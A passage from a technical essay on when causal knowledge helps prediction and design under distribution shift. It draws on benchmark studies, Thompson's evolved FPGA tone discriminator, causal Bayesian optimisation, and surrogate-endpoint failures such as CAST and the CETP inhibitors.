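where x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features, and s is 1 in training. If s stays at 1, a model that uses x and r does better than one that uses x alone, and if s becomes −1 it does worse. When x and r are independent with mean zero, we can work out where the change happens. The full model misses by (s − 1)(b·r), apart from noise, and the model with x alone misses by s(b·r). The full model is therefore better until s drops below ½. A correlation can lose almost half its strength and still be worth using at full weight.

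However, r appears in the equation that generates y, so it is as much a cause of y as x is, but the size of its effect changes. The simulation shows that dropping an unstable feature helps if the feature changes enough, whether or not it is causal.

### Missing causes and wrong omissions

Unrecorded causes are another possible explanation. For deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt's causal set has five of the 7,491 features, which can't describe everything that affects whether a patient survives. Other features can act as proxies for the missing causes, as greenness did for soil.

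Zuo and Wang's two applications are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. On the bicycle rentals, keeping only stable features did far worse than least squares. On the census incomes, choosing features to suit each state reduced the average error only from 0.6165 to 0.6140, a difference much smaller than the variation between groups of states. The shifts between states can therefore rarely have made features seriously misleading. Neither dataset records the missing causes, so we can't check whether the other features were standing in for them. A stronger test would be to hide a known cause in part of the data and check whether the advantage of non-causal features grew.

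In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) generated 3,450 prediction tasks, each with 40 to 1,000 features, from simulated data, where researchers can record every variable. A variable's *Markov boundary* consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Given these, no other feature helps to predict the variable. If heavy crops and wind both bend stems in the nursery, the Markov boundary of yield is soil, water, bent stems and wind. It excludes greenness, provided the soil is measured exactly.

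With unlimited data, the boundary and the full table predict equally well, but with limited data every unnecessary feature adds error. For least squares with normally distributed data, n records and p features that include the boundary, the average extra error is

σ²p / (n − p − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. With 1,000 records, using 200 features adds about 25% of the noise variance, and using 20 adds about 2%. In the simulations, giving a model the true boundary cut its typical error by a median of 35% for ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. The median was 12% for TabPFN, a pretrained neural network for tables, and only 2% for lasso regression, which already discards most useless features by itself.

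The gains mostly disappeared when Wan and colleagues had algorithms estimate the boundary from the data. With 200 features, the most reliable algorithm improved ridge regression in 98.9% of tasks but TabPFN in only 37.4%. Another improved TabPFN in no more than 5% of tasks at any size, because it left out more than half of the boundary. Leaving out a necessary feature usually harms prediction more than including a useless one, and more data doesn't remove that harm.

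The training and test data in these simulations come from the same distribution, so the study doesn't directly test performance in new environments. But it helps explain Nastl and Hardt's results. Their strict causal sets leave out every effect of the outcome and every doubtful cause, and their discovery algorithms selected few features or none. Models using either set of features would probably lose accuracy even if the distribution stayed the same.

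### Using a causal graph without keeping only causes

Choosing features is only one way to use causal knowledge. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) describes a diagnostic tool for lung cancer that uses two recorded features, chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes pain, and aspirin relieves it. Doctors also prescribe aspirin to smokers, who get lung cancer more often, but the data don't include smoking. Prescribing habits differ between hospitals, so the link between aspirin and cancer does too.

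Neither feature is a cause of cancer, so a model restricted to recorded causes would have nothing to work with. Nor is there any stable set of features. Pain alone doesn't work, because how often pain goes with cancer depends on who takes aspirin. Subbaswamy and colleagues instead treat aspirin as if someone had set it from outside, which removes the prescribing rule from the product of mechanisms. The probability of cancer is then proportional to

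P(cancer) · P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

Suppose 10% of patients have cancer. Without aspirin, 80% of those with cancer and 20% of the others have pain. With aspirin, these figures fall to 40% and 5%. For a patient in pain, the formula gives a probability of cancer of 31% without aspirin and 47% with it, because aspirin would probably have relieved pain from other causes. The formula accounts for aspirin's effect on pain but not for the association between aspirin and smoking, so the result doesn't depend on the hospital's prescribing habits, as long as the rate of cancer and the effects on pain stay the same.

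Subbaswamy and colleagues report that their method was competitive with methods that learn only from data when tested on real data, where the true graph was unknown. The result is modest, but their method removes one unstable mechanism and keeps the rest, an approach that comparisons of causal and non-causal columns don't test.

### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shifts

If a cue reverses in a new environment, models that rely on it more should do better in training and worse in the new environment. In many benchmarks, however, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the target, and plotting one accuracy against the other gives points along a rising line. This pattern is called *accuracy on the line*. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that such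 benchmarks contain no shift that makes spurious correlations harmful, and so can't show whether removing those correlations helps. According to a related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the non-causal correlations in a suitable benchmark must reverse in the target environment or become weak enough compared with the noise.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that many image collections in DomainBed and WILDS, a later suite built from real applications, show accuracy on the line. This would explain why ordinary training does so well on them. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that sharply change some mechanisms.

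The argument is sound for comparing methods, because we can't learn which method copes best with broken correlations if no correlation breaks. But a developer also wants to know how often such breaks occur, and keeping only the benchmarks where ordinary training fails would make failure look normal. Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks weren't chosen to favour one side, though they aren't a random sample of real changes either. Their results suggest that causal features are seldom the better choice under moderate shifts in tables about people. Nastl and Hardt say that supporters of causal methods now need to provide real datasets where these methods succeed. They name two medical candidates, predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital and predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the records system.

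A benchmark with a harmful shift may still be too hard for current methods. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that specialised methods do well on tasks like Colored MNIST because the cue is simple and shifts strongly. The shifts in DomainBed are subtler and involve many features at once. Even with the easy cue in the paper's version of Colored MNIST, IRM closed only part of the gap between ordinary training and a model that saw only grey images. With 500 training images, accuracy in the new environment was 69% for ordinary training, 72% for IRM and 82% for the grey-image model. The gap was smaller with 2,000 images, where the figures were 90%, 91% and 93%.

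### Averages, worst cases and actions

A rise in average accuracy can hide a fall for some people. If a new model is 5 points more accurate for 70% of patients and 5 points less accurate for the rest, its average rises by 2 points. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the target data of widely used benchmarks for groups of examples on which models that did better in training did worse. They found such groups in benchmarks that show accuracy on the line overall, and some made up more than half of the target data. Such a search will find some groups by chance, but the examples in these groups also shared recognisable features, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

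The theorem favouring causal predictors is about the largest error across a set of environments, whereas Nastl and Hardt measured average accuracy in each task's single target environment. As they point out, their results therefore don't contradict the theorem. In their simulations, too, causal features became the best choice only when the shift was strong.

In the equation with x and r, suppose that the noise and b·r each have variance 1. The full model's squared error is 1 if nothing changes and 5 if s reverses, while the model with x alone has an error of 2 in both cases. The model with x alone has the lower worst-case error, but its average error is lower only if the chance of a reversal is above one in four. A hospital that could not tolerate an error of 5 might choose it even if the chance were smaller.

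These benchmarks also do not test what happens when someone acts on a prediction. Having health insurance may help to predict diabetes in every domain, because people with diabetes have more reason to buy it. A model that used insurance would pass every test that Nastl and Hardt ran, but a search for ways to lower its predicted risk could still select cancelling the policy, which would not cure diabetes.

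A stable cue can also fail once people use the prediction for a new purpose. Zech and colleagues note that X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show the chest tube used to treat it. A network that relies on the tube could be accurate at every hospital, since they all treat the condition this way. But if an emergency department used the network to decide who needs a tube, the network would miss patients who had not yet received one.

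## Engineering trials: evolved circuits, computer settings and advertising

Many engineering searches, unlike the benchmark comparisons, intervene at every step. A program builds a candidate or applies a setting, measures the result, and uses the measurement to choose what to try next. Each score measures the effect of an intervention, so a change that has no effect, like leaf dye, doesn't improve the score, but the winning design can still fail in a new environment.

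### A circuit that suited one corner of one chip

Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes a search he ran at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s. The search configured a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic and wiring a computer can quickly rewrite. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

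The search could use a block of 10 by 10 logic cells, each linked to its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits specified the whole block. The block had no clock or outside component to time the input. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, so many people thought the task was impossible.

The search used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, and began with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the average output voltage during each burst. The score was the size of the difference between the averages for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The algorithm made the other 49 from parents chosen with a bias towards high scores, often by joining parts of two strings, and added an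 average of 2.7 random mutations to each.

At first, the search got stuck on circuits that copied their input to their output. These circuits earned a few points because the instrument that averaged the voltage responded slightly to frequency. Thompson rescaled the readings so that copying scored zero. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit showed no visible faults. The run ended at 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks.

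Thompson then held cells at 0 or 1 to see which ones the circuit needed. Only 32 cells mattered, and several of those had no wired path to the output. Holding one of these cells constant made the circuit perform much worse, although no other cell used its result. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Later analysis found that they lay on or beside the paths of signals whose timing was critical.

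That analysis also showed that the circuit was inactive during the high half of each wave, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the high half ending, the output reflected how long that half had lasted. Neither a digital simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips worked. One guess was that an unintended capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the wave, but the analysis could not confirm this.

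### Why the circuit failed elsewhere

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Within about 5°C of 31°C, as during the search | Correct for both tones |
| 43.0°C | Output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes dropped to 0 volts |
| 23.5°C | Output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts |
| A different block of cells on the same chip | Score about 7% lower |

The circuit's only measure of time was the behaviour of its own components, which changes with temperature. At 31°C, it gave a steady 5 volts above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz. Heating or cooling the chip moved these limits until one of the tones fell between them.

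The failure on the new block was easy to repair. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and a further 100 generations restored a perfect score. At five seconds per circuit, those generations amount to about seven hours of testing.

The unconnected cells contributed to the circuit's success, as holding them constant showed, so this isn't confounding. A rule that kept only causal features would have kept them. But the output also depended on the temperature and on the exact delays of that block of silicon, which hardly varied during the search. A circuit that suited only those conditions could therefore score as well as one that would work anywhere. Similarly, giving everyone treatment A was best only where most patients were young.

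A simpler circuit shows how small physical differences can have large effects. Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, describes an oscillator that Thompson had evolved in simulation. It produced a 4 kHz signal from the difference in frequency between two faster oscillations. If those ran at 10.004 and 10.000 MHz, speeding up the first by 0.1% would add 10 kHz to it, raising the difference from 4 kHz to 14 kHz.

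Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, tested newer chips. They first loaded a hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%. They then evolved a different oscillator on one chip, scoring it by how close its number of pulses per second came to a target, and tried the winner on the other three. It gave no output on two of them and ran at about 30 kHz, the wrong frequency, on the third. On its original chip, heating to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. The result does not show how fragile such circuits usually are, because it comes from a single evolved circuit whose frequency was unsteady even on its original chip.

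Conventional digital design avoids much of this fragility. Designers let every voltage settle fully high or low before the next step, usually on the tick of a clock, so the exact delays don't matter as long as they stay within limits that the manufacturer guarantees. Circuits designed this way generally need more components. Thompson's search did not require voltages to settle, and its circuit probably used much less silicon than a conventional one would have.

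### Scoring on several chips

To find a circuit that works under many conditions, a search can score every candidate under many conditions. Thompson's original paper proposed using about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, tried a version of this with five chips. He evolved the final population from the tone experiment further, with the chips held at the limits of the conditions the circuit should tolerate. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases.

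Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, also scored circuits under a range of conditions, but supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that the circuits could use or ignore. The evolved circuit used the clock. This time a digital simulation behaved exactly like the real circuit, so the circuit didn't depend on effects that the simulation left out. Because the experiment combined the clock with varied conditions, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

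A later experiment isolates the effect of the scoring more clearly. In *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (2020), Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, including Thompson, evolved circuits that steered a small robot around obstacles. In ten runs, they scored the circuits only on the top half of a chip. All ten winners worked there and failed on the bottom half, where one made the robot spin on the spot. In ten further runs, they picked one half at random for each trial, much as domain randomisation varies an agent's training levels. All ten winners worked on both halves.

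The second set of runs shows that the search can find circuits suited to both halves. It doesn't show that such circuits would work on a chip the search had never used, because the search had evaluated circuits on both halves. Garvie and colleagues had only one chip and left that test to future work.

They also found that testing one circuit could affect the score of the next. In runs that evolved circuits to recognise spoken words, some circuits improved with repeated testing, probably because charge built up on the chip. These circuits spread through the population until a new variant discharged the chip, and scores suddenly fell. Loading random configurations between tests removed the problem. Testing on more chips would not have helped if every chip had kept its charge between tests.

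### Causal Bayesian optimisation

Thompson's search made about 250,000 tests. When each trial takes a season or is expensive, a search may be limited to a few dozen. *Bayesian optimisation* works with so few trials by fitting a statistical model to the results so far. It chooses the next trial using the model's predicted result for each possible setting and the uncertainty of that prediction. The usual version ignores how the settings affect one another. Virginia Aglietti and colleagues added a causal graph in *Causal Bayesian Optimization* (2020).

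Suppose the nursery's staff can set compost, water and leaf colour. They can choose from eight sets of variables to control, counting the choice to control nothing. Leaf colour doesn't affect yield in the nursery's graph, so the search can discard the four sets that include it.

The staff can sometimes do better by leaving a variable alone than by controlling both compost and water. Suppose an automatic valve waters a bed whenever a buried sensor finds it dry, and nobody records the sensor's readings. Half the beds are dry. A bed yields 10 if it is dry and watered or damp and unwatered, and 4 otherwise. Leaving the valve alone gives an average yield of 10, while watering every bed, or none, gives 7. The graph shows that the bed's hidden dryness affects both watering and yield, so the search also considers sets of variables to control that leave out water. Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim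 worked out how to use the graph alone to identify all the sets that might be best, and causal Bayesian optimisation uses their result.

Next, the method builds a model for each remaining set of variables. Before any trials, it predicts the effect of each intervention from existing records where the graph allows. Suppose the staff used to give compost mainly to poor beds:

| | Share given compost | Yield with compost | Yield without compost |
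|---|---|---|---|
| Poor beds | 80% | 6 | 4 |
| Good beds | 20% | 10 | 8 |

If half the beds are poor and half are good, the composted beds in the records yield 6.8 on average and the others 7.2, so compost looks harmful. In the graph, the original soil affects both which beds got compost and how much they yielded. Weighting each kind of bed by its share of all beds gives an average yield of 8 with compost and 6 without. The model starts from these adjusted averages and is less certain where there are few records.

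Finally, the search chooses a trial by its *expected improvement*, which is the average amount by which the result would beat the best one so far, counting worse results as zero. If the prediction is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, and the best result so far is b, this equals

(m − b)Φ(z) + sφ(z), where z = (m − b)/s

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is the height of its bell curve at z. Suppose the best yield so far is 6. Setting compost alone has a predicted yield of 6.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and setting both compost and water has a predicted yield of 5.5 with a standard deviation of 2. Their expected improvements are 0.54 and 0.57, so the more uncertain option is slightly better despite its lower mean. But the method divides expected improvement by the cost of the trial, so compost alone scores higher if setting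 two variables costs twice as much as setting one.

After the trial, the method updates the model for that set of variables and chooses again. It can also use a step to collect ordinary records, which take fewer resources than a trial and improve the starting predictions.

### When the graph is wrong

Some errors in the graph only waste trials. If the graph leaves out the effect of soil on who got compost, the model starts by predicting a yield of 6.8 with compost instead of 8. If this prediction has the same weight as one harvest and later harvests average 8, the estimate rises to 7.4 after one trial and 7.7 after three. An unnecessary arrow, such as one from leaf colour to yield, expands the search to include options that cannot help.

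An arrow missing from the causal graph can leave a search with an error it never corrects. If the dye protected plants from strong sun, leaf colour would affect yield, but a search using the original graph would never dye a leaf and so could never discover this. Leaving out the hidden cause behind the valve could also make the search ignore the best option, which was to leave the valve alone.

The nursery measured the yields in its trials, so it knows roughly what the winning plan produces at home, whatever the causal graph. A better plan may exist. Predicting the winning plan's yield on the hill also requires the assumptions that make an effect transportable.

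In the original method, each set of variables has its own model, so a trial of compost and water together gives the model for compost alone no information. Aglietti, Damoulas and colleagues linked the models in *Multi-task Causal Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2020). Their method uses the causal graph to calculate the effect of compost alone as an average of its effects at different water levels. If composted beds yield 9 when wet and 5 when dry, and half the beds are naturally wet, the method predicts an average yield of 7 for compost alone without needing to try it.

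Sharing information in this way saves trials but spreads mistakes. In the valve example, watering every bed gives 7 and watering none gives 7. A graph that omits the hidden dryness would therefore predict 7 for leaving the valve alone, but the true figure is 10. The more trials the staff run with the valve forced on or off, the more certain this wrong prediction will appear.

### Settings for a new computer

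Computer systems can have hundreds of settings, such as processor speeds and memory buffer sizes. Engineers may have plenty of measurements from one machine or workload and need good settings for another, where each measurement is slow or expensive. Md Shahriar Iqbal and colleagues designed *CAMEO* (2023) for this problem.

An ordinary model of the old system can pick up correlations that will not hold on the new one. Suppose a program's response time and the number of times it fails to find data in fast memory both rise when many users are connected. The model may then rely on these failures to predict response time, even if they add little delay themselves. On a machine with more fast memory, the failures become rare but just as many users are connected, so the model will predict faster responses than the engineers get.

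CAMEO uses the measurements to learn a causal graph of how settings affect performance. It looks for causes whose effects stay the same between environments, restricts the search to a smaller set of settings, and then uses Bayesian optimisation with measurements from the new environment. Reducing thirty on-off settings to eight, for example, would cut the number of combinations from more than a billion to 256.

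Iqbal and colleagues compared CAMEO with several other tuning methods, including SMAC, a widely used Bayesian optimiser; ResTune, which reuses experience from earlier database tuning; and Unicorn, an earlier causal method. They report that CAMEO improved significantly on the other methods in tests on machine-learning systems, a video-analysis pipeline and a database. The tests measured the performance of the settings each method chose, rather than prediction accuracy.

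The reduced search depends on the learned graph. A setting that controls how the system uses disk space as extra memory may make no difference on a machine with memory to spare, but be crucial on one with less memory. If CAMEO drops the setting because it had no effect on the first machine, later trials can improve the other settings but not this one. Measurements from the new machine can reveal the change only if they include different values of the setting.

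### Advertisements after a policy change

A search engine has a policy for choosing which advertisements to show and where to place them. Before changing the policy, the company wants to predict how many clicks the new one will produce. It has enormous logs from the old policy, but in those logs the most relevant advertisements usually appeared at the top. Suppose the click rates are as follows, and the new policy will mix relevant and irrelevant advertisements equally in both positions:

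| Position | Relevant advertisement | Irrelevant advertisement | Average in the logs | Average under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10% | 4% | 9.4% | 7.0% |
| Lower | 6% | 2% | 2.4% | 4.0% |

The averages in the logs come from data in which 90% of top advertisements and 10% of lower ones were relevant. Based on these averages, the top position appears to add 7 percentage points, but it adds only 3 on average under the new policy.

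The company could break this link by choosing advertisements and positions at random for a while, but that annoys users and loses revenue, so it can collect only a little randomised data. In *Causal Transfer Random Forest* (2021), Zeng, Bayir and colleagues combine a small randomised dataset with the logs. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which sorts cases into groups through a series of tests on their features. The method uses the randomised data to choose the tests, then uses both datasets to estimate the click rate in each group.

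In the example, randomised data would show that position and relevance each matter, so the trees would split on both, giving the four groups in the table. Within each group, the click rate is the same in both datasets, so the logs can safely supply millions of extra cases.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on Microsoft's Bing advertising platform, where they predicted clicks and used the predictions in a system for choosing policy settings. The method did better than most alternatives when the distribution of features changed. They tested a change that matters in practice, and their randomised data provided causal information that they could not have obtained from any amount of logs.

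The method still relies on the recorded features being sufficient. If nobody had recorded relevance, the trees could split only on position. The randomised data would give the correct 7.0% for the top position, but if the logs were 99 times larger, the company would use a pooled estimate of 9.4%, because almost all the data would come from the logs. Using only randomised data in each group would avoid this bias, but the estimates would be noisier.

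### Designing from old data alone

Sometimes no new trials are possible until the design is finished. In *offline model-based optimisation*, a program fits a model to old designs and their scores, then searches for the design with the highest predicted score. Researchers design proteins, materials and robot parts this way. The nursery did the same when it maximised C + 0.8S.

The search tends to find designs for which the model's predictions are too high, often in regions with little data. One remedy is pessimism, which lowers predictions for designs unlike those in the data. For example, the program might subtract twice the standard error from each prediction. A design with a predicted score of 10 and a standard error of 3 then gets 4, and ranks below one with a predicted score of 7 and a standard error of 0.5, which gets 6. Trabucco and colleagues' *Conservative Objective Models* (2021)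 instead trains the model to give lower scores to the designs that a search would reach by following its predictions upwards.

Pessimism could help with the nursery's overwatering. Few home plants received more than 3 units of water, so a flexible model's predictions would be uncertain above that level, and the search would avoid those amounts. A straight-line model's predictions might still have low uncertainty there, because fitting a straight line assumes that the trend continues.

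The other remedy is to assume more structure. Suppose a design has ten parts, each with four versions, which makes 1,048,576 possible designs. If the score is a sum of five terms, each depending on a different pair of parts, the model has to learn only 16 values per pair, or 80 in all. It can then predict the score of a new combination from pairs it has already seen. Kuba and colleagues develop this idea in *Functional Graphical Models* (2024). If two parts from different pairs interfere with each other, the model will miss it, and the search may combine them because each looks good separately.

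The graph in such a model shows which variables interact in a formula, not which ones affect each other in the world. The nursery's formula already has the simplest possible structure, a sum of one term for water and one for greenness, but it still rewards dyeing. Pessimism doesn't correct this either, because plenty of home plants are one unit greener than average.

Offline data isn't always confounded. If a laboratory makes each protein exactly as specified and tests them all in the same way, the scores reflect what the proteins do, just as Thompson's scores reflected what his circuits did. But the way people choose and test designs can introduce confounding. Suppose two laboratories test equally many proteins, and the first has an instrument that reads 2 units too high. If 90% of the first laboratory's proteins are long and only 10% of the second's are, long proteins will appear to score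 1.6 units better on average, even if length has no effect. The designers could remove this error by comparing proteins within each laboratory, if they know which laboratory tested each one. Otherwise, they would need to make a few long and short proteins and test them on the same instrument.

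## Randomised drug trials with substitute endpoints

Finding out whether a heart drug saves lives can take thousands of patients and several years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement, such as cholesterol or the number of irregular heartbeats, that stands in for a *clinical endpoint*, such as a heart attack or death. According to NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), trials with surrogate endpoints are easier, faster and cheaper, mostly because they need fewer patients. Many drugs that lower blood pressure or cholesterol also prevent strokes and heart attacks, so the substitution often works.

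A surrogate is a proxy, and a randomised trial that also counts deaths tests it directly. The trial assigns the drug at random, so the sickest patients are equally likely to end up in either group. Researchers can then compare the drug's effects on the surrogate and on survival. However, the trial randomises only the drug, not the surrogate. Removing a patient's irregular heartbeats requires some treatment, which may have other effects.

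### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors were unusually likely to die suddenly if the lower chambers of their hearts produced many early, extra beats. Doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed these beats hundreds of thousands of times because it seemed obvious that the drugs would prevent sudden death. According to the NIH, many thought it would be unethical to give some patients a placebo.

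The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) did so anyway, with three drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine. *Preliminary report* (1989) describes the design. Patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour and noticed few or no symptoms from them. Before randomisation, the researchers tried the drugs on each patient and used a portable heart monitor to check whether the extra beats were suppressed. By the end of March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients, and the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 (75%). The researchers randomly assigned only those patients to a drug or a placebo.

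Because of this *run-in*, every patient who entered the comparison in CAST had already responded to treatment. This ruled out the most obvious explanation for a failure to save lives, that the drugs hadn't suppressed the beats well enough.

After an average of 10 months, 33 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died of an arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 of the 725 on placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. In the final report, which NEJM Clinician summarises, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug had died from any cause (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients who took a drug.

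The trial continued with moricizine as CAST-II. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), the researchers looked for patients at higher risk, who might have more to gain, and added a placebo group to the run-in. They stopped early again because too many patients on moricizine died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug, and a long-term benefit looked unlikely. The original run-in had no placebo group, so it could not have revealed such early deaths, and CAST may have understated the harm.

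### Two routes to death

Heart damage can make extra beats a good predictor of death but a poor target for treatment, because a scar from a heart attack can both cause extra beats and kill the patient in ways that don't depend on them. Suppose that extra beats don't affect the risk of death, and that half of heart attack survivors have a large scar. Of these, 80% have frequent extra beats and 10% die within a year. Of those with a small scar, 20% have frequent extra beats and 2% die within a year.

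In this example, 3.6% of patients without frequent extra beats die, compared with 8.4% of those with them. A drug that suppressed the beats would leave the scars in place, so 8.4% of these patients would still die. A doctor who attributed the difference to the beats would instead expect the drug to prevent more than half of their deaths.

The drug can also affect survival without acting through the substitute endpoint. Encainide and flecainide slow the electrical signals that make the heart contract, and in scarred muscle a slowed signal can circle back and set off a lethal rhythm. If this killed 5 patients in every 100, the death rate in the example would rise to 13.4% while the monitor showed a steadier heart. The harmful dye in the nursery had the same structure, because it improved leaf colour but lowered the yield.

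CAST measured only the drugs' total effect on deaths, which combines the effect of suppressing extra beats with the drugs' other effects. The drugs caused about 4.8 extra deaths per 100 patients, which could mean that suppression did nothing and the other effects killed 4.8, or that suppression saved 2 and the other effects killed 6.8. So the trial showed that these drugs were dangerous and that the inference from the surrogate was wrong, but it didn't show that extra beats are harmless. The moricizine result makes a large benefit from suppression less likely, though moricizine works in a similar way and may share the side effect. Implantable defibrillators act on the lethal rhythm after it starts, and NIH notes that trials have shown they save lives.

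### The surrogate paradox

The *surrogate paradox* occurs when a treatment improves a surrogate, a better surrogate goes with better outcomes, and the treatment still makes outcomes worse. The name comes from a 2007 paper by Hua Chen, Zhi Geng and Jinzhu Jia. Statisticians have since published several sets of conditions that rule the paradox out. In one version, S is the surrogate, scored so that higher is better, and Y is the outcome, also scored so that higher is better. A randomised treatment cannot do harm on average if:

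- for every level s, the share of patients with S above s is at least as large with the treatment as without it;
- among untreated patients, the average of Y never falls as S rises;
- at every level of S, treated patients do at least as well on average as untreated ones.

The proof has two steps. The first gives the untreated patients the treated group's distribution of S, which cannot lower the average of Y under the first two conditions. The second replaces the untreated patients' average outcome at each level of S with that of treated patients, which cannot lower the average of Y under the third condition. The result is the treated group's actual average.

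The first condition is about the whole distribution, because an improved average is not enough. Suppose a drug lowers a harmful blood marker by 10 points in the 90% of patients whose level was already safe, and raises it by 20 points in the 10% whose level was dangerous. The marker falls by 7 points on average, but the drug does harm, even if the marker causes the disease and the drug has no other effect.

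The third condition is the hardest to check because it requires comparing the outcomes of treated and untreated patients, and developers use a surrogate because they don't have those outcomes yet. They can replace the missing data with causal assumptions. If the treatment affects the outcome only through S, and nothing confounds S with the outcome, then patients with the same S do equally well in both groups. Both assumptions failed in the example of the scars. Even if the drug had had no side effects, patients whose extra beats it eliminated would have died more often than patients who had never had them.

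A correlation between surrogate and outcome within one trial cannot replace these conditions. Patients whose extra beats disappear on a drug may live longer because their hearts had less damage to begin with. A trial of one drug, however large, also gives only one effect on the surrogate to compare with one effect on the outcome. Another drug may change the surrogate by the same amount but have a different side effect. A better test is to compare many treatments that act in different ways and see whether those that improve the surrogate more also prevent more events. LDL cholesterol, the "bad" kind, passes this test well. Kausik Ray, a professor at Imperial College London, says in an interview (Campbell, 2026, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*) that lowering LDL by five different pathways has reduced cardiovascular events, by about 22% for each 38 mg/dL reduction.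 HDL cholesterol, the "good" kind, has done much worse on this test.

### Four drugs that raised HDL cholesterol

People with more HDL cholesterol have less heart disease, so drug companies looked for ways to raise HDL cholesterol. One target was cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP), which moves cholesterol between the particles that carry fat in the blood. Blocking CETP raises HDL cholesterol, and a strong blocker also lowers LDL cholesterol.

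Four of the CETP inhibitors reached large trials. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease* (Schmidt, Hunt and colleagues, 2021) pooled 15 placebo-controlled trials with 79,961 participants. European Biotechnology's *CHMP backs first CETP inhibitor after two decades of failure* gives the dates when the companies abandoned the drugs.

| Drug | HDL cholesterol | LDL cholesterol | Pooled effect on patients | End of development |
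|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | +52% | −20% | Odds of death 56% higher, of cardiovascular disease 22% higher | Pfizer, 2006 |
| Dalcetrapib | +29% | −1% | No clear effect on heart attacks | Roche, 2012 |
| Evacetrapib | +132% | −37% | No clear effect on heart attacks; odds of death 16% lower, at the edge of significance | Eli Lilly, 2015 |
| Anacetrapib | +130% | −38% | Odds of a heart attack 11% lower | Merck, 2017 |

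Torcetrapib, a case of the surrogate paradox, raised HDL cholesterol and also lowered LDL cholesterol, which almost everyone accepts as a cause of heart disease. A surrogate can therefore lie on the causal path to the outcome and still mislead, if the drug also affects the outcome by another route. With torcetrapib, that route probably ran through the adrenal gland. Schmidt and colleagues cite convincing evidence that the drug acts there through the hormone aldosterone, which could explain why it raised blood pressure.

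The other three drugs provide more direct evidence against HDL cholesterol as a substitute endpoint. Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL cholesterol but had no visible effect on heart attacks. Anacetrapib reduced coronary events in REVEAL, a trial of more than 30,000 patients, but the reduction was about the size expected from its effect on non-HDL cholesterol alone, based on earlier statin trials.

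### Genes as natural trials

*Mendelian randomisation* uses inherited gene variants to estimate a causal effect. A child receives one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so a variant that lowers LDL cholesterol divides people into groups somewhat as a trial does. Smoking or poverty in adulthood can't have affected which variant a person inherited. Suppose carriers have 0.2 mmol/L less LDL cholesterol than other people and 8% lower odds of heart disease. A reduction of 1 mmol/L is five times as large, so its estimated odds ratio is 0.92⁵, or about 0.66, a 34% reduction in the odds.

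The method is valid only if the variant affects the disease solely through the measured trait. If the same variant also lowered blood pressure, the calculation would wrongly attribute that benefit to LDL cholesterol. Geneticists call this problem *horizontal pleiotropy*, and it corresponds to a drug's side effect in a trial.

Genetic studies and trials agree on LDL cholesterol. For HDL cholesterol, a 2012 study by Benjamin Voight and colleagues examined a variant that raises it and has little effect on other blood fats. If HDL cholesterol protected people as strongly as its correlation with heart disease implied, carriers should have had about 13% fewer heart attacks than non-carriers, but they had as many. Schmidt and colleagues call the genetic evidence on HDL cholesterol as a whole inconclusive. They note that HDL cholesterol is a total across several kinds of particle, some associated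 with more heart disease and some with less.

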